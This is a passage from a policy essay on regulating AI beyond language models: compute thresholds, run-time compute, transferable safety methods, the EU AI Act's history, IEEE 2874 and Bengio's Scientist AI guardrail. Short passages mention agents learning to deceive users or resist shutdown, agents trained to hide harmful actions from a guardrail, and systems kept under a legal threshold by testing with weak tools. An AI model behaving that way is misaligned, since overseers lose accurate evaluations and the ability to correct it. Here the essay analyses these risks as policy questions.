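| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 58,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 5.8 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 58 million |

The same chip would have to run at full speed for about 1,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

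AXIOM plays simple games with coloured shapes. It is not dangerous, and no sensible law would require its developers to file a safety plan. The example shows only that a compute threshold gives no information about a system that learns in a very different way. If someone found a method that needed as little compute as AXIOM but worked in the real world, its training compute would give regulators no reason to look at it. Steven Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like superintelligence, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is much larger than AXIOM's total but only a fifth of the lowest threshold in the table.

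The EU's compute count may also miss most of the work done by symbolic programs. It includes only floating-point operations, which work on numbers with a decimal part, whereas the American laws also count operations on whole numbers. A program that searches through logical possibilities may use very few floating-point operations and have no training stage. It could run on a supercomputer for a year and still have a compute total close to zero under the EU rules.

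A fixed threshold also becomes outdated for language models themselves. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about two years. According to Anthropic's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. If that figure includes every stage of training that counts under the state laws, those models are not "frontier models" in California.

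Lowering the compute threshold also has drawbacks. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Sacks may be right that a threshold of 10^25 will soon include many ordinary models, but a threshold of 10^26 already leaves out some of the best. Compute has become a weaker guide to capability, so any single threshold will produce both kinds of error.

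### Compute spent after training

Training compute thresholds don't count the compute a finished model uses to work on a problem. This omission became much more important with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which gave better answers when they had more time to think. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, written soon after their release, asked whether the EU should extend its thresholds to cover run-time compute.

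Toby Ord argued in 2025 that if developers increase run-time compute instead of training compute, a model below a legal threshold can perform as well as one above it. For example, a developer might spend 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, on training a model with 100 billion parameters. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations. Working through 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10^18, or 10,000 times as many, without changing the model's legal status.

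Ord distinguishes run-time compute used after release from run-time compute that a developer uses to improve the next model, for example by having the current one write solutions to learn from. The laws count some of the latter. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning, and the EU's recitals include producing synthetic training data before release. The laws therefore mainly miss compute that companies and their customers use after release.

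Better software around a model can have a similar effect. For example, changing the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A threshold for run-time compute would be harder to apply than one for training compute. A developer can calculate training compute once, but each customer may use a different amount of run-time compute for each task, and the total for a popular chatbot mostly reflects the number of routine requests. Regulators would need to limit compute per task or require tests at the highest compute setting on offer. In the meantime, cost provides some protection, because an ability that takes thousands of dollars of compute per use will spread more slowly than one that takes a few cents.

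Other approaches make the distinction between training and use less clear. AXIOM spent most of its 552 milliseconds planning, which could count as run-time compute. Counting only the model updates would cut its total to 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP. Sutton wants to build systems that never stop learning, so their training compute would keep rising as long as people used them. If a thousand copies each learned from a different owner, someone would have to decide whether to add up their compute or count each copy separately.

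### The case for compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are still useful because they are easy to apply and developers can estimate their compute before training starts. Public repositories hold more than a million AI models, too many for any regulator to test for dangerous abilities, but nearly all of them were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 10,000 H200 chips working for a month, at the speed assumed earlier, and a project with that many chips leaves purchase records and electricity bills that an outsider can check.

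Capability tests cannot replace this entirely. They require a finished model, so a developer would not know its legal duties until it had paid to train one. Developers and regulators may also disagree about which tests matter. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider these points when it reviews the definitions each year. The department must favour simple rules that let developers know early whether they are covered and that outsiders can verify.

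The defence works best when a threshold is only a first filter and another procedure catches its mistakes. In the EU, providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. The state laws have much less provision for correcting mistakes. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might one day pose catastrophic risks that could require new legislation. Until then, the law only encourages developers to report critical incidents involving smaller foundation models. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change the definitions itself.

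*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports the states' emphasis on transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular design into law. But transparency rules must also define who they cover, and if the definition misses a new approach, developers using that approach don't have to publish anything.

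Lawmakers could set different thresholds for different kinds of model. Biden's executive order set one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. But to choose a sensible threshold for another approach, lawmakers would need to know how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. An approach that matched language models with a thousandth of the compute would need a threshold a thousand times lower. If its scaling exponent were different, that ratio would change as the systems grew.

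### Which safety methods would transfer

Google DeepMind's plan for developing AGI safely, published in April 2025, explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will continue, meaning roughly that developers will keep improving learning systems through more compute, more data and better algorithms. It also assumes that capabilities will not jump far ahead of the resources going into them, whereas Byrnes expects such a jump. The plan favours methods that engineers could quickly add to existing training processes.

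This is a reasonable choice for the next few years because researchers can test such methods on real systems today, whereas they would have to guess how an unknown approach might fail. A large neural world model would probably still satisfy the assumption, but AXIOM would not, because it uses neither neural networks nor gradient descent.

| Safety method | Neural world model or reinforcement learning agent | AXIOM or a symbolic program |
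|---|---|---|
| Written questions about dangerous knowledge | No | No |
| Tests of behaviour in simulated tasks | Yes, with new tasks | Yes, with new tasks |
| Probes of a neural network's internal signals | Mostly | No, but people can read many variables directly |
| Learning from people's comparisons of behaviour | Yes | Possibly, as a way to set preferences |
| Training on written principles | No | No |
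| Isolation, access limits and an off switch | Yes | Yes |

Evaluations written for language models can be reused on other kinds of AI if they test what a system does rather than what it can say. A developer could put almost any agent in a simulated computer network and see whether it breaks into other machines. But an exam on dangerous chemistry only works on systems that can read. A world model would score zero, and a careless regulator might mistake that for evidence of safety. Robots would need new tests, such as whether a robot told to clear a room stops when a person steps in its way. Some checks rely on reasoning that a model writes out in words, so they would not work on a system that reasons in another form.

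Many interpretability tools, which help researchers find out what happens inside a model, should also work on neural networks other than language models. A probe, for example, is a small program that learns to detect whether a network's internal signals represent a particular fact. Researchers have used probes to find chess concepts, such as king safety, inside AlphaZero. Labelling a signal takes more work without text, however. A researcher studying a language model can read the passages that activate a signal and often see what they have in common, while one studying a world model has to compare scenes or movements and may have no word for the feature they share.

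AXIOM has no neural network for probes to examine, but its developers have less need of probes because its variables represent properties such as an object's position, colour and shape. Before AXIOM acted, the developers could display the path it predicted for each object over the next 32 steps. A person could check that plan for a few objects. In a much larger system with millions of clusters, people might still be able to read each cluster but not understand their combined effect.

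Training methods vary more in how much they depend on language. Some companies train language models on written principles or on stories of AI systems behaving well, which only works if the system learns from text. Learning from human preferences is much more general. In 2017, before the method became famous through chatbots, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one about 900 times. Engineers might be able to use such comparisons to set the preferences of an active inference agent.

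Physical and digital security depends least on the approach to AI. Developers can isolate almost any system from the internet, limit what it controls and require human approval for serious actions. But protecting a model's parameters from theft, which SB 53 requires large developers to address, helps only if the parameters are hard to recreate. A language model that took months to train is worth guarding. AXIOM can relearn a game in less than two hours, and its code is public. If a dangerous system were nearly as quick to train, its developers would have to protect the method, including the papers and code that researchers normally publish.

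## When to regulate an approach that may advance suddenly

Lawmakers who want to cover approaches other than language models can write rules now, while nobody knows what those approaches will do, or wait until one of them is powerful and widely used. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is expensive. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem and recommended decisions that people can later reverse or correct.

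Because approaches to AI advance at different speeds, governments face both halves of the dilemma at once. Language models are already hard to change. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. World models have few customers, but investors have already put billions of dollars into them. Almost nobody depends on active inference, so governments could still shape it easily, but they can learn little about what to require from a system that plays simple games.

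### Knowledge and control

The dilemma is milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, separates what regulators know about a risk from how well they can control it, and looks for cases where at least one is favourable.

New technologies often cause familiar harms. Regulators could limit pollution from new engines because they already understood what the fumes did. Similarly, a household robot can crush a hand whether its controller is a language model, a world model or an active inference agent, so governments can write rules on force, speed and emergency stops now. Harms nobody has seen yet are much harder to plan for. The article also lists AI among technologies too varied and loosely defined to control as a single technology.

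Good control over a technology can make up for poor knowledge of how it might fail. Engineers could not predict every way a nuclear power station might fail, but there were few stations, competent organisations ran them, and designers added several layers of protection. Training runs that need thousands of chips in a large data centre offer some of the same advantages, but an approach that needed only ten chips would not.

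Research can be easier to pause than a product. In the 1970s, biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while they assessed the risks, and then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The researchers knew one another and relied heavily on public money, which made the pause easier to arrange. Governments have less influence over a privately funded company like Ineffable Intelligence.

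### How the AI Act came to cover ChatGPT

The European Commission designed the AI Act to regulate AI by its use, with strict duties for a program that screened job applicants and none for a spam filter. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they can do both jobs and thousands of others. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describe how the EU added rules for them.

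| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2021 | The Future of Life Institute and others warn about general-purpose AI | 4 |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of member states, suggests separate treatment | 7 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts a text with duties for general-purpose systems | 20 |
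| June 2023 | Parliament proposes tiered rules for foundation models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a final version | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |

The Commission had tried to define AI in a technology-neutral way. Its 2021 definition listed machine learning, symbolic reasoning, Bayesian estimation and search, so it would have covered active inference agents and theorem provers. The gap arose because the drafters assumed each system would have a purpose known in advance.

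The technology also predated the proposal, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier. Uuk argues that ChatGPT merely made a known problem impossible to ignore. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these rules, has an interest in describing the process as a success, but the warning did come 15 months before ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised legislators. Both accounts can be true, because a warning from a few organisations could still leave most legislators unprepared.

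In November 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament and the Council still agreed on binding duties, but the Commission could not enforce them until more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

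The EU was also lucky with the timing, because ChatGPT arrived while the text of the AI Act could still be changed. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models a month after the Act entered into force, and the Act's compute thresholds still don't count the computing power that customers use after a model's release.

The EU also passed other parts of the Act before it was ready to apply them. Companies can show that a high-risk system complies by following official technical standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. By then the EU had amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, and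 EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval later that month. High-risk rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time.

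### A standard that came early

IEEE 2874 is an attempt to write rules for a technology before it is widely used. It is a technical standard for the "spatial web", a proposed network in which robots, sensors and software agents share descriptions of the world and permissions to act in it. The Spatial Web Foundation began working on the standard in 2020 with IEEE, the engineering organisation behind the Wi-Fi standards, and VERSES promoted it heavily.

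The standard includes a language for describing people, places and things, and a protocol for exchanging information and permissions. A hospital might use them to publish a rule that delivery robots may enter a corridor only at certain hours and with a valid credential. A robot's software would check the rule before it entered. VERSES AI's *The Future of Global AI Governance* calls this "law as code" and presents it as a future-proof way to govern increasingly independent machines, including the company's own active inference agents.

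About 300 people took part in developing the standard over five years, according to VERSES AI, and IEEE approved it on 28 May 2025. IEEE (2025) describes the content as identical to a document supplied by the Spatial Web Foundation. Gabriel René, who chaired the working group, was also chief executive of VERSES. Outside review may have improved the foundation's draft before IEEE received the final version, but the working group was hardly a neutral body choosing among competing designs.

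The standard is still active, but there is little evidence that people use it. *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved* lists five components whose detailed implementation standards, which engineers need to build products that work together, were still under development. IEEE's page for the working group showed no active projects in December 2025. The clearest claim of use is in VERSES AI's *Use case*, which describes the company's work to integrate the standard into its own technology, but VERSES gave up AI in June 2026.

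The standard is not restricted to active inference, so developers of language-model agents could still adopt it. It would help them manage what an agent may do and where, but a regulator could not learn from it whether the agent was dangerous.

### The cost of being early or late

An unused voluntary standard mostly wastes its contributors' time. If 300 people each gave 50 hours a year for five years, at $100 an hour, their time would cost $7.5 million. An unnecessary law could cost far more, because every company it covered would have to comply. It could also stop a small developer from testing an approach that might have been safer than language models.

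Suppose an early rule costs C and would prevent harm worth B if the approach became important before the government could otherwise act. If the probability of that is p, the rule is worth having when

p × B > C

If p is 10%, spending $7.5 million on preparation is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $75 million of harm. A law that costs companies $1 billion would have to prevent more than $10 billion. Governments can therefore afford cheap preparation for many approaches that will probably fail, but they need much better evidence before they impose expensive duties.

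The harm from regulating too late is harder to estimate. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up, and that controls eventually caught up. Regulating late works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, regulators may have no time to catch up.

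### Could the technology change before the law applies?

The waiting-time rule from the section on forecasts gives a rough idea of the risk. The chance of another major change within t years is t/(t + a), where a is the time since the last one. The AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, or 3.33 years. Counting nine years since the transformer,

P = 3.33/(3.33 + 9) = 27%.

If a law proposed today took as long as the AI Act to enter into force, there would be about a 27% chance that a comparable change would overtake it first. This estimate depends heavily on the length of the process and on which past event counts as the last change.

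| Time until the rules apply | Since reasoning models (a = 2) | Since the transformer (a = 9) | Since modern deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| 12 months | 33% | 10% | 6% |
| 40 months | 63% | 27% | 17% |
| 64 months | 73% | 37% | 25% |

The 64-month row corresponds to the time before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose AI. The rule used to estimate these probabilities counts only the invention of new methods and leaves out changes in which method leads. If a new method needed two years to spread, it would have to appear in the first 16 months of a 40-month process to spread before the process ended, which has a probability of 13%. But an existing rival method could take the lead sooner.

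Passing laws faster would help only a little, because a law has to work for years after it passes. If a law takes 40 months to pass and stays in force for ten years, the chance of a major change during that whole time is 60%. Cutting the process to 12 months lowers the chance only to 55%. Being able to update the law quickly when the change comes matters more.

### Ways to keep rules up to date

A law could apply to any system that passes a test of dangerous ability, whatever its design and however little compute it used. Someone would have to run the test often, because scores can rise quickly. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from almost zero to more than 60% in about six months. With annual tests, a system would on average pass the legal threshold six months before anyone found out. Quarterly tests would reduce the delay to about six weeks. The software around a model can also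 change its score, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer could keep a system below the threshold by testing it with poor tools. A law could reduce these problems by applying to any system that either exceeds a compute threshold or passes a capability test. Developers of large models would still know their duties before training, and the test would catch some of the smaller systems.

Lawmakers could also avoid naming a technology. Broad definitions tend to include ordinary software, which is partly why the Council narrowed the Commission's definition of AI in 2022. But narrow definitions are easy to escape. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of scientists getting around attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research as their methods advanced. A broad definition does less harm if it imposes only a light duty, such as telling the regulator that a system exists.

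Parliaments can let a regulator update the details. According to a 2023 paper from the Council of the EU, the Council wanted in 2022 to let the Commission adjust the requirements for general-purpose systems. The final AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk, and leaves many practical details to a Code of Practice. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the code, which appeared 11 months after the Act entered into force. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to obey the Act. Gstrein and colleagues raise doubts about the Act's democratic legitimacy, and moving more decisions from elected legislators to officials could make that problem worse.

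Delegated powers also have a legal limit. The Commission can change what providers of general-purpose models must do, but it can't use a code for such models to regulate a system outside that category. Only legislators can add a category, so they need to review the law regularly. With a = 9, the chance of a major change between reviews is 31% if they are four years apart and 10% if they are one year apart. But frequent reviews also give companies more chances to lobby for weaker rules and make planning harder for them.

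Regulators can monitor rival approaches to AI before writing rules for them. Chatellier studied world models for the innovation laboratory of France's data protection authority, and planned to cover the technology and its implications for personal data and the AI Act. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff by July 2026, and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to serious risks. In discussions reported in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, participants called for similar global early-warning systems.

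Monitoring does little good unless someone acts on the warnings. The Future of Life Institute warned the Commission in August 2021, but Parliament did not propose its tiered rules until 22 months later. Most warnings will also be false. In the invented example from the section on earlier approaches, 50 of 100 challengers looked promising and only five of those won. A regulator who imposed strict rules on all 50 would be wrong 45 times, so the first response to a warning should impose little burden, such as a request for test results. A sudden jump of the kind Byrnes expects might produce no warning.

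Governments could prepare tests and draft rules in advance and apply them only once an approach reached a set level of ability. For the AI Act, 14 months passed between Parliament's position on foundation models and the law's entry into force. If a finished draft cut the whole process from 40 months to 14, the chance of being overtaken in that time would fall from 27% to 11%. But the drafters would have to guess what the new approach would be like, and an old draft might suit it no better than the 2021 proposal suited ChatGPT. Preparing tests is probably safer than drafting detailed duties, because researchers can try the tests on early systems and correct them. Work on the tests also needs to start early. According to ITU, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered the four to five years it took to develop an international standard on AI risk management far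 too long.

### Changing which technologies come first

Governments and donors can also try to influence which approaches advance fastest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in 2002. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues applied it to research funding and regulation, proposing to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it.

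The order in which AI capabilities arrive can matter even if total progress stays the same. Suppose AI that can find and exploit software flaws will arrive in five years, and AI that can repair them reliably will arrive in seven. The world would be exposed to such attacks for two years. Delaying the first by a year and bringing the second forward by a year would close the gap.

Besides defences like this one, Sandbrink and colleagues include technologies that make a dangerous technology safer and those that replace it. Their main precedent is low-emission energy. Governments subsidised solar power when it was expensive, manufacturers learned from each new order, and the price of panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Here the increasing returns in W. Brian Arthur's model helped a challenger. But customers can use solar electricity in the same way as electricity from any other source, and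 a safer kind of AI may lack that advantage.

The principle also requires people to know which technologies will reduce risk, so it faces the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. For example, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed learning from human preferences partly to make AI follow people's wishes. It did that, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted far more money to the field. A country or company that delays a technology may also lose its lead to one that does not. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that prediction and intervention will work only in some cases, but argue that the principle can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

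### Can a safer approach catch up?

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, an approach that researchers would speed up for the sake of safety. It would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that AI agents trained to pursue goals or imitate people may learn to deceive their users or resist being switched off.

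The design has two main parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. A second component uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will harm a patient. One theory, with a probability of 70%, implies a 1% risk of harm, and another, with a probability of 30%, implies a 40% risk. The system would answer

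0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%.

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would answer 1% and might approve a dangerous drug. Like an active inference agent, Scientist AI would weigh probabilities, but it would have no preferences to act on.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was above a limit. The limit would have to be very low for agents that take many actions. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, one would cause such harm about every ten days.

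The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't establish that a very capable system of this kind would give honest probabilities. Removing goals from the model may also not be enough. A user could ask which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, and the program and the model together would be an agent. Developers would have to restrict the system's use as well as its training.

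Catching up with language models would also be difficult. If the new approach started two years behind a leader that gained 14 points a year, it would be 28 points behind. To close that gap in four years, it would have to gain 21 points a year, 1.5 times the leader's rate. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. OpenAI takes in that much in about 13 hours, at the annualised rate it reported for 2025. Scientist AI may also earn too little to fund its development, because customers who want software written or travel booked will usually prefer an agent that does the whole job.

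LawZero could save time by building on an existing language model, but that model might bring the habits of imitating people that Bengio wants to avoid. It could be more useful for language-model companies to add Scientist AI's methods for estimating uncertainty to their own systems, which might become safer even if Scientist AI never became the leading approach. But those methods might also make agents more capable, and so speed up the approach that Bengio considers dangerous.

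As a guardrail, Scientist AI would have to understand an agent's plans well enough to recognise a harmful one, but it would not have to match language models at everything. Governments could create demand for it by requiring independent guardrails on agents that control important systems, but doing so before anyone had shown that the method worked could lock in a weak safeguard. They could first pay for trials of whether the guardrail can stop agents trained to hide harmful actions. The requirement could then set only a level of performance, so that any approach able to reach it could compete.
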